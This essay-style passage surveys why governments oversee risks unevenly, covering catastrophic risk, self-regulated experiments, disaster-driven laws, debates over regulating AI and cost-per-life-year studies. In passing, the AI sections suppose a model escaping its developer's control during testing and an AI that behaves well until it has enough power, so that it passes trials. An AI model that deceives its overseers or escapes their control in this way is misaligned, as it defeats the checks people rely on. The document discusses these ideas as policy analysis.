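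Catastrophic risks are often in that position, and many also have no obvious agency to handle them. Before covid-19, public-health specialists knew that a severe pandemic was possible, but no single agency was clearly responsible for preparing the country. Livermore found in 2022 that it was hard to name even a default agency that should start thinking about the risk from advanced AI.

Most of the people such a catastrophe would harm also cannot vote in American elections, because they live abroad or have not been born. A one-in-a-million yearly risk is tiny over a presidential term, but it adds up to about a 5 per cent chance over 50,000 years.

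Livermore argues from how the law works and does not count the good rules that agencies failed to propose, so he shows how neglect can happen but doesn't measure its extent. His examples suggest that the neglect isn't inevitable. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies a dozen public letters urging action on particular problems, and one helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Livermore wants to build on that precedent with a regular review of catastrophic risks.

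### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Sometimes the agency with authority over a risk also creates it. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) examines what happens when American agencies decide whether their own research is safe enough. His two cases are NASA's use of plutonium to power spacecraft and a particle collider at Brookhaven, a Department of Energy laboratory in New York State.

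The collider was built to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2000, some people worried that a collision might produce a speck of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could slowly convert the whole Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to look into it. They concluded that theory ruled the disaster out, and also pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it.

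Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, calculated that on one of the panel's models, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk was no greater than about 1 in 10,000. The panel had called this "a comfortable margin of error". The true risk could have been zero, but if it were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be more than 700,000 deaths. When they regulate others, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. After Kent objected, the panel dropped the word "comfortable" and recalculated the ceiling as 1 in 100,000.

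A second team, at the European laboratory CERN, wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. The team's analysis had shown only that the yearly risk was at most 1 in 500 million, so the chance of disaster over 500 million years could still be high.

Johnson gives several reasons for such lapses. The physicists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would get far more than their share of the experiment's benefits. Richard Posner, a judge who has written on catastrophic risk, noted that every member of the panel either planned to work on the collider or wanted its results. Agencies also protect their programmes, and experts are no better than other people at taking an unprecedented disaster seriously.

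Outsiders could do little about it. The Department of Energy regulates its own laboratories, and proposals in the 1990s to put them under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission failed. The federal government is immune from most lawsuits unless it consents to them. Environmental law requires an agency to study a project's consequences, but allows the project to go ahead however bad they are.

Johnson picked two extreme cases, and he accepts that the probability of disaster was small in both. Mistakes in a safety paper also don't prove that the danger is real. His evidence better supports a narrower claim, that how closely the government examines a risk depends on who creates it. An AI company that tests its own models has a similar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other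 industries.

### Laws written after disasters

A disaster often overcomes this inertia. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it to. A bill to reform the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933, and in 1938 Congress passed an act requiring makers to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe before selling it.

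The next major reform followed thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) report that more than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, and they credit the scandal with the clinical trial rules that Congress passed in 1962. Most of the victims were outside the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had held up the drug's approval under the 1938 act.

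Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story broke. The new law required makers to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was the birth defects it caused. Congress acted when it did because of the disaster, but much of the law came from Kefauver's existing campaign.

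In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people on board. Air traffic controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, so the pilots had to watch for each other. Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, with authority over air traffic and safety. Eguiluz and colleagues report that the chance of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years. They give much of the credit to regulation, though better engines, radar and training must have helped too, and the figures alone can't separate these causes.

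In Wilson's terms, a disaster makes the scattered beneficiaries of a rule identifiable and gives the campaigner an audience. Rules made after disasters also tend to stay in place. Livermore reports that when the Obama administration told agencies to review their existing rules, the agencies found several hundred worthwhile changes. The number of rules for drugs or aircraft may therefore reflect how many disasters each has had, as well as how dangerous each is now. These three cases can't show how often disasters lead to new rules, because a list of famous reforms leaves out the disasters that changed nothing.

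A hazard that kills a hundred people every few years will lead to new rules in this way, but one with the same expected harm concentrated in a single rare catastrophe may lead to none before the catastrophe happens. Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, and the law that followed has covered every patient since. If the first disaster wiped out humanity, or left AI permanently beyond human control, nobody could pass such a law afterward.

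Smaller accidents might come first and serve as a warning. It is encouraging that Congress acted on thalidomide, a disaster mostly in other countries. But legislators tend to deal with the accident they have seen. If an AI system brought down a bank's payments for a week, Congress might impose strict rules on AI in banking and do nothing about loss of control. Reform can also come without a catastrophe. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, although by then the public could already imagine a nuclear disaster.

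### When an industry asks for rules

Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the first federal aviation safety law, the Department of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules. Many aircraft makers and operators had asked for the law, which no single famous crash had prompted. Stunt flyers in worn-out military planes crashed often enough to frighten away passengers and investors, and a federal certificate would help the public tell a sound aircraft from a dangerous one. The government also paid for beacons and other navigation aids, which made the arrangement look much like client politics.

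The 1926 act is a counterexample to the claim that industry resists regulation until people die. It fits the broader view that incentives decide, but almost any outcome would. Supporters of that view can say that a company opposes a rule to avoid the cost, or supports one to gain customers' trust or hinder its competitors. They can test the view only by working out who will gain and who will lose before they know what happened.

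AI companies might one day ask for rules for the same reason aircraft makers did. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside audits would let customers adopt AI with more confidence, and a developer could well agree if hospitals or banks won't buy its models because they don't trust them. But nervous air passengers in 1926 feared dying in a crash, while a hospital buying an AI system worries about wrong diagnoses and leaked records, and bears only a tiny share of any risk to humanity as a whole. Customer pressure would therefore do more to make AI products reliable than to prevent a catastrophe.

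## The view that uneven oversight is reasonable

In both the psychological and political explanations, uneven oversight is a failure. Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists argue instead that a careful government would choose much of this unevenness, because a hazard's total expected harm is a poor guide to how much the state should do about it. Some of their reasons, if correct, justify less oversight of advanced AI, while others justify only a different kind of oversight.

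### Known remedies for familiar hazards

If regulators care about marginal risk reduction, the harm that one more unit of oversight prevents, it makes sense to have strict rules for milk and fewer for a worse hazard that nobody knows how to reduce. Dairies can make milk safe by heating it to about 72°C for 15 seconds, which kills the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and most of the other germs that once made raw milk dangerous. This costs little, and an inspector can check the temperature records in minutes. Aviation and restaurant rules also mostly require things that engineers and cooks already know how to do.

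AI may be a hazard of that kind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that developers cannot build a model that nobody can misuse. For example, a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or other private information. A rule that made models refuse such requests would either block honest marketers or miss the criminals. Defenses outside the model, such as email filters and safer browsers, work better.

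This argument overlooks that a regulator can keep a product off the market without knowing how to make it safe. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide's approval even though she could not make the drug harmless to a fetus. Withholding a product is nearly always an available remedy, but people then give up its benefits, so the argument must also assume that those benefits are worth the risk. Rules can also lead companies to develop remedies. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut their main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent, before any device that could do so was ready for mass production. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

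A lack of known remedies is therefore a good reason to delay writing detailed technical standards, but not to skip research into remedies or give up the power to refuse approval.

### The value of waiting

A regulator who waits may learn something that leads to a better decision. Suppose a new product is as likely to be dangerous as harmless. A permanent rule would cost $400 million and, if the product is dangerous, would prevent $1 billion of harm. Imposing the rule now passes a cost-benefit test, since its expected benefit is $500 million, which is $100 million more than its cost.

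Now suppose a year of ordinary use would reveal whether the product is dangerous, and a dangerous product would do $100 million of harm in that year. A regulator who waits pays for the rule only if the product turns out to be dangerous. She then gains $1 billion minus the $100 million of harm and the $400 million cost of the rule, or $500 million. If the product is harmless, she gains and loses nothing. Waiting is worth $250 million on average, $150 million more than acting now.

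That result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

| What changes | Value of a rule now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $250 million |
| The year teaches the regulator nothing | $100 million | $50 million |
| The year does $600 million of harm | $100 million | $0 |
| The rule costs $900 million after a year | $100 million | $0 |
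| Repealing the rule after a year recovers $300 million of its cost | $250 million | $250 million |

People who favour waiting mostly dispute the last row. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early rules are hard to undo. American rulemaking involves so much procedure that agencies avoid updating old rules, and this can lock in early designs and protect the companies that already comply. Mississippi, for example, required social media platforms to check their users' ages. Two small rivals to the big platforms were affected. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

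Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that rules lock in categories too soon. If a law classifies all AI in insurance as "high-risk", software that reads scanned forms may face the same duties as software that decides claims.

An expiry date would make a rule easier to undo, but the regulator must still be able to learn while the rule is in force. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has argued for lighter technology rules for over three decades, argues in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* that people learn about a technology mainly by using it and making mistakes. A duty to report accidents would speed up that kind of learning, whereas a ban would stop it.

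### Collingridge's dilemma

The third and fourth rows of the table describe a problem that the British academic David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Later generations understood the larger problems, but by then they lived in suburbs where they needed a car.

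Waiting is therefore a mistake if the harm is irreversible or the technology becomes entrenched before the evidence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators were slow to act on social media and could be too late with AI if people adopted it very fast. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, but they said the rate of adoption should be watched. By December 2026 the evidence looked less reassuring. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, faster than operators can guard against the risks.

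Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than regulate everything early, because early rules would often target the wrong problem. Applied to AI, this principle supports patience about a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the company can fix it quickly. The case for patience is much weaker when a developer publishes a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall every copy.

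### Consent, fairness and dread

Two hazards can kill the same number of people and still deserve different treatment. A mountaineer chooses the risk and enjoys the climb, while a family downwind of a smelter did not choose the fumes and may gain nothing from the metal. It also matters how the risk is spread. A hazard that kills a hundred people a year across a large country poses a tiny risk to each person, but if all the deaths happen in one town of 10,000, each resident has a 1-in-100 chance of being killed by it each year.

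British safety policy makes such distinctions. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers. For members of the public put at risk by someone else's activity, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

Dread can also be a legitimate reason for uneven oversight. People who live in fear are worse off even if the disaster never happens. A disaster that kills half a town also leaves the survivors without the doctors, teachers and relatives who would have helped them, so its harm can go beyond the deaths themselves.

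But governments can use these reasons to excuse almost any pattern of rules after the fact. Sunstein's electric-shock evidence is grounds for caution in accepting them, since neither consent nor fairness can explain it. Money spent on a dreaded hazard also can't be spent on a less frightening one that kills more people, and those people have a claim to fair treatment too.

In any case, these considerations favour more oversight of advanced AI, because almost nobody who would die in an AI catastrophe has agreed to the risk and no one can opt out of it.

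Kapoor and Narayanan raise a different question of fairness, about who should bear the burden of rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call a government action more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an action has, the stronger they think its justification should be. If a government limits which models a company may release because criminals might misuse them, that action has at least the first two features. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

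Governments do sometimes burden innocent people to stop a few others from doing harm. American pharmacies must keep some cold medicines behind the counter and record who buys them, because a few buyers would turn them into methamphetamine. The point about responsibility is also weak if the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, since the company would then be the source of the harm. Leaving AI alone also relies on a controversial belief, that the risk is small enough for everyone else to bear.

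### Laws that already apply

Some critics deny that AI is lightly regulated. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, points out that American regulators already oversee software in the industries where its failures could kill people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers reactor software, the Federal Aviation Administration covers aircraft software, and the Food and Drug Administration covers medical device software. He thinks governments should regulate problems rather than technologies, just as they outlaw stabbing people but not making knives.

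General law fills many of the gaps. In testimony to Congress, Thierer lists consumer protection, civil rights, product recalls and liability for defective products, and notes that the heads of four federal enforcement agencies issued a joint statement about their existing powers over automated systems. Dickinson prefers to let judges extend old principles case by case, since fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. Similarly, the White House's AI framework of March 2026 would create no new federal body to write AI rules and would leave particular uses to the regulators that know each industry, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*.

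This is a good reply to Tegmark's comparison with sandwiches, at least for some products. A company that wants to sell hospitals an AI system for reading X-rays generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration first.

The reply is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because these laws mostly apply to uses and to harm that has already happened. If a model escaped its developer's control during testing, there might be no bank, hospital or airline involved, and so no industry regulator with clear authority. Courts could do little after a catastrophe that left no one able to pay damages. The knife analogy fails for the same reason. Governments control plutonium itself rather than rely on punishing whoever sets off a bomb. Existing law therefore justifies fewer new rules for AI in lending or medicine, but it doesn't justify having none for the most capable models.

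### Permissionless innovation

Thierer argues that the main drawback of strict rules is that they prevent benefits that would otherwise have occurred. His book contrasts the precautionary principle with "permissionless innovation". Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, society restricts an invention until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, anyone may try an invention unless those who want to restrict it make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and people deal with other problems as they arise.

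Thierer's model of success is the internet, which he says was "born free" of existing regulators. Entrepreneurs could launch a service without asking anyone, and nobody could have predicted most of what they built. He contrasts this with taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber, and with the Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information from its $99 genetic test. The US government also once restricted the export of encryption and investigated a programmer for releasing it, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

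Precaution can also cause deaths. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer calls nuclear power the "ultimate example" of a technology that precaution has stifled. Coal supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have, and its air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

Thierer accepts some precaution. He told the interviewer that there are better grounds for it when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm must meet all five conditions, this test excludes rare catastrophes such as hazard B from the first section. In his book, Thierer proposes a better test, which is to compare benefits and costs rigorously in each case. The $10 million measure against hazard B would pass it.

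That comparison should include the benefits lost to delay. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman partly do this in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which attacks a bill that would pause advanced AI development and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure shows how much investors have at stake, but it doesn't measure AI's benefits. Extinction would eliminate all of those benefits, whereas a pause would postpone most of them, though anyone who died waiting for a cure that AI would have found would lose them permanently.

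Thierer also warns that rules protect large companies, which can afford the paperwork. That concern supports exempting small developers as much as it supports having no rules. Rules also sometimes help innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, and say use of small drones grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* describes a critique of permissionless innovation with the same conclusion.

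There is a strong case for permissionless innovation, and so for less oversight, when an invention's mistakes are small and easy to correct. Deciding what to do about AI also requires some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Rivalry with China

Strict rules might also move AI development elsewhere without making it safer. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Republican House leaders endorsed the White House framework and said Congress must act to "beat China in the global AI race." The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that the United States is already ceding ground to China out of fear of open models, which anyone can download.

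The argument holds only if rules would slow American companies substantially, China would not slow down too, and falling behind would be worse than the risk the rules remove. All three are open to doubt. Many safety rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would take developers little time. China has made companies register public chatbots since 2023, although those rules are largely about political content. Narayanan and Kapoor add that careless use of AI mostly harms the country that allows it, which gives each government a reason to be careful whatever the other does. They compare this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

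Their comparison covers accidents such as a failed hospital system, but not loss of control over a very powerful AI, which could harm every country wherever it began. If an American and a Chinese programme each carried an independent 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 9.75 per cent. An American halt would reduce it to 5 per cent, provided China did not respond by taking more risks. A treaty that stopped both would reduce it to zero. Rivalry is therefore a reason to doubt the value of one country stopping alone and to seek rules that both would follow.

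### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay combines several of these arguments into a general view of AI. By calling AI "normal", they mean that it is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they describe electricity and the internet as normal too.

They treat the invention of AI methods, the making of products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages take time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.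 One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The case shows why hospitals should be cautious, and that some were not cautious enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and so to notice if it behaves dangerously. An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those trials. They regard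 such deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly by using AI to detect it. Much of their disagreement with people who fear loss of control is about whether developers can solve it.

They think nobody can give well-founded probabilities for AI catastrophes, so they want policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity to withstand shocks and limit damage, which includes early-warning systems, better defences for hospitals and power grids, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose "nonproliferation", policies that restrict powerful AI to a few developers. They argue that the techniques are already widely known and that a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly exposed if a model leaked. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models,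 could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. The president can sometimes restrict a few companies with a single decision.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position further. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Someone in the second group might say that AI cannot cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years.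 Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask how regulators could make drug testing faster. They want serious institutional reform and say resilience, now the most neglected defence, must become central.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being continuous with earlier ones. It still concludes that the policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more urgent. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work, notes that the original essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

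Resilience would require more public effort, much of it directed at hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers instead of AI developers. It is a strong defense against misuse, because defenders can block an attack at several points. It would help less against an AI that could get past all of those defenses, a case Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative.

### Gathering information before imposing limits

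Uncertainty about AI is a reason to find out more. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat better evidence as a policy goal in its own right, through research funding, transparency requirements, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes that the federal government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

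In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to adopt a "learning period" moratorium on AI rules. But a moratorium doesn't produce information by itself. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models, and some will not publish it unless the law makes them. A moratorium that also blocked reporting duties would leave the government waiting without learning, as in the second row of the table.

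Congress has designed a learning period more carefully before. In 2004 it largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft, so that the industry could experiment. Companies had to tell passengers the risks and then get their written consent. The agency could still step in after a death or serious injury, and companies still needed a licence to launch, which protected people on the ground who had not consented to the risk.

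## How large the gap is when measured in lives and money

Critics and defenders of uneven oversight disagree partly about how large the gap is. If governments spent safety money sensibly, an extra dollar would save about the same amount of life whichever hazard it was spent on. Since the 1980s, economists have compared the costs of hundreds of safety measures to see how far practice is from that ideal.

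### The cost of a year of life

The best-known collection is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which draws on published economic analyses of 587 interventions that lower the chance of premature death in the United States. They include vaccinations, advice to stop smoking, aircraft safety measures and limits on benzene.

The original analysts had counted costs and benefits in different ways, so the researchers converted the results, where they could, into the net cost of saving one year of life. A measure that prevents the death of a 45-year-old who then lives to 80 saves 35 life-years. The researchers included costs no matter who paid them, and subtracted savings such as avoided medical bills. They also discounted future benefits, so a life-year counted for about 5 per cent less with each year of delay.

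Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year saved. The median cost per life-year also differed greatly between types of intervention.

| Type of intervention | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

The median toxin control therefore cost 58 times as much per life-year saved as the median injury-reduction measure and almost 150 times as much as the median medical intervention.

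A wide range in cost-effectiveness doesn't prove that anyone is wasting money, because an expensive measure does damage only if somebody pays for it while a cheaper one goes undone. Most long lists of ways to do good include some very poor ones, and Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* describes very large differences among health, education and climate programmes too.

Tengs gave an example of this in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and treating those who had it cost $236 per life-year saved, but a fifth of black newborns were not screened. Plants that refine phosphorus spent $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions, at $5.4 million per life-year saved. Screening the remaining newborns would cost about $45,000 a year and save 192 life-years. If the phosphorus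 plants spent $45,000 less on these controls, their workers and neighbours would lose about 0.008 life-years, or three days.

The arithmetic is hard to fault, but nobody has the authority to move the money from emission controls to hospitals. The owners of the phosphorus plants pay for the controls, so they would keep the $45,000 if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxed its rule. Raising the same sum for hospitals would require a separate decision.

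### Moving the money to save 60,000 lives

Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, then asked what would happen if someone made every such trade at once. Their 1996 study, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, used the 185 interventions for which they had national figures.

They first estimated current spending on each intervention by multiplying its full national cost by the share of people who already received it, according to experts. For example, sickle cell screening for all black newborns would cost about $227,000 a year, and 80 per cent received it, so current spending was about $182,000. By this method, the 185 interventions together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years.

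Tengs and Graham then ranked the interventions by cost per life-year and imagined spending the same $21.4 billion on them in order, starting with the lowest. The money would fund every intervention below about $600,000 per life-year and none above, and would save about 1.23 million life-years, 636,000 more than current spending did. They put the gain at 60,200 lives a year, or between 10 and 11 discounted years per life.

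Tengs used a smaller set of interventions to show why the ranking has to use cost per life-year. Americans were spending about $210 million on ten interventions that saved 7,645 life-years. Spending the same money first on the measures that reached the most people would save 8,999, and starting with the cheapest programmes would save 8,367. Starting with the lowest cost per life-year would save 9,325. This method always saves the most life-years, so the study's contribution is its estimate of how many the country loses by spending the money differently.

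Graham called the loss "statistical murder". He later ran OIRA, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, under George W. Bush, and he cited the 60,000 lives to Congress as a reason to reform regulation. But many of the 185 interventions are medical, so we need figures for rules alone to judge regulators.

### Comparing regulations with each other

John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, had published such figures in 1986 in *A Review of the Record*. He collected every federal rule he could find that aimed to prevent deaths and had fairly complete estimates of risk, benefit and cost. He found 44 out of many hundreds. Agencies had issued 26 of them, rejected eight and were still considering ten.

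Morrall mostly used the agencies' own forecasts, but he lowered estimates of risk and effectiveness that he thought were inflated. He counted 50 avoided hospital stays as one avoided death, and he discounted costs and benefits at 10 per cent a year.

His table, reprinted as *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*, runs from a 1967 rule on car steering columns, at $100,000 per life saved, to a proposed limit on workers' exposure to formaldehyde, at $72 billion. Among rules that agencies had issued, a 1978 limit on arsenic in workplaces cost $92.5 million per life saved, over 900 times as much as the steering column rule. Four rules on car design accounted for three-quarters of the lives that all 26 final rules were expected to save.

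The widest gap was between rules to prevent accidents and rules to prevent cancer. The median safety rule cost $500,000 per life saved, and the median cancer rule cost $37.6 million. At those rates, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives if spent on safety rules and 27 if spent on cancer rules. Morrall attributed much of the difference to the law. Safety statutes generally require rules to be "reasonable" or "practicable", whereas several health statutes require nearly absolute protection.

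He cautioned that the 2,000 lives depend on finding more safety rules as good as the ones in his sample. Once every new car has a collapsible steering column, spending more on them won't save more lives. His figures are also averages, and the cost per life can vary widely within a single rule. For a proposed rule on explosive dust in grain elevators, most of the benefit would have come from large export elevators and most of the cost from small country ones. The rule would have cost an average of $2.8 million per life saved, but much more for each extra life saved by including the small elevators.

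In *Economic Foundations of the Current Regulatory Reform Efforts*, Viscusi (1996) used an updated version of Morrall's data to determine which rules would pass a cost-benefit test that valued a life at $5 million. Half of the 24 final rules he lists would pass, including every rule from the aviation and road safety agencies. Viscusi noted that their parent, the Department of Transportation, was unusual in applying cost-benefit analysis to its own rules and refused to issue any that cost more than about $3 million per life saved. Most of the failures came from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces.

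In 2002, the Office of Management and Budget made its own comparison, *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, which covers ten rules from 1995 to 2000. Six of them appear below.

| Rule | Agency | Life-years saved per year | Cost per life-year (2001 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for forklift drivers | OSHA | 146 | Below zero |
| Padding to protect heads in car crashes | Transportation | 8,360 to 10,007 | About $50,000 |
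| Child restraints in cars | Transportation | 370 to 515 | $105,000 to $331,000 |
| Nitrogen oxide emissions | EPA | 1,590 to 3,390 | $373,000 to $714,000 |
| Methylene chloride, a solvent | OSHA | 96 | $1.16 million |
| By-products of disinfecting drinking water | EPA | 0 to 5,130 | Below zero to infinite |

Safety rules again tended to be cheaper than health rules, but the range is far narrower than in the earlier tables. Excluding the drinking water rule, the most expensive rule cost about 23 times as much per life-year as the padding, rather than hundreds or thousands of times as much. OMB did not choose the ten rules at random, so they can't show that regulation had improved, but they do suggest that the most extreme ratios are not typical of the rules agencies issue.

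The drinking-water rule shows how imprecise these estimates can be. It might save nobody, which would make its cost per life-year infinite, or it might save thousands of life-years and more money than it costs, which would make the figure negative, so we can't tell whether it belongs at the top or the bottom of a ranking.

### Rules that never took effect

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University who had opposed Graham's appointment, made the most thorough criticism of the 60,000 figure. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she went back to the studies that Tengs and Graham had taken their data from.

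Ninety of the 185 interventions in the follow-up study were environmental measures under the EPA. Heinzerling found that the agency had put only 11 of them into force and had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79. Nine of the ten most expensive interventions in the larger study were toxin controls, and no agency had implemented any of the nine. The most expensive, a limit on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was never proposed, although Graham described it as an EPA standard that "imposes" that cost.

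A reallocation can only use money that somebody is spending. Tengs told the Senate that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 interventions as not implemented. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 environmental measures that were never in force as partly or fully implemented. These included a ban on 21 asbestos products, which a court overturned in 1991.

Tengs answered that companies might have adopted some of the controls without being required to, and that the experts she consulted thought so. Heinzerling replied that no company would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life-year on a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Her reply is strong for most of the list but weaker for asbestos, which many manufacturers were abandoning anyway because they feared lawsuits. The study didn't publish its implementation figures for each measure, so outsiders could not check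 them.

Heinzerling also found that the list included some measures more than once. Emission controls at phosphorus plants, the expensive measure in Tengs's example, appeared five times. The repeated entries show how uncertain the estimates are. One analyst put the cost of controlling arsenic at glass plants at $2.3 million per life-year and another at $51 million, and two estimates for a ban on a type of home insulation were $11,000 and $220,000. If competent analysts can differ by a factor of about 20 over one measure, a gap of that size between two different measures may reflect only the uncertainty in the estimates.

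The sample was also narrow. Of the 90 environmental measures, 81 fell under the asbestos provision or an air pollution provision that Congress had rewritten in 1990, so the study was a poor guide to environmental law as a whole. Tengs and Graham considered moving money only between life-saving programmes, and didn't ask whether the country would save more lives by also using money spent on bombers or tobacco subsidies.

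Most of the 60,000 would probably remain if rules that existed only on paper were excluded. Tengs's 1997 report allows a rough check. It repeated the exercise for 139 government regulations alone and estimated that they cost $4.11 billion a year. Assuming these were part of the 185, rules that existed only on paper account for at most about a fifth of the $21.4 billion. Removing that money would cut the hypothetical budget at the expensive end of the ranking, where each dollar does the least to save lives.

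But those lives are weak evidence about regulation. According to Heinzerling, more than half of the gain would come from medicine, and less than 2 per cent, or about 1,200 lives a year, would come from rearranging the EPA's spending within the agency. The typical missed opportunity was a doctor's failure to advise a patient to stop smoking. The only large missed opportunity in toxin control was helping householders keep out radon.

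Tengs separately estimated that, for regulations, the same $4.11 billion could save 211,000 life-years instead of 94,000. At the follow-up study's ratio of life-years to lives, the gain is roughly 11,000 lives a year. Heinzerling's criticism applies much more strongly to this number, because rules that never took effect could make up a large part of such a small total.

### Discounting and missing benefits

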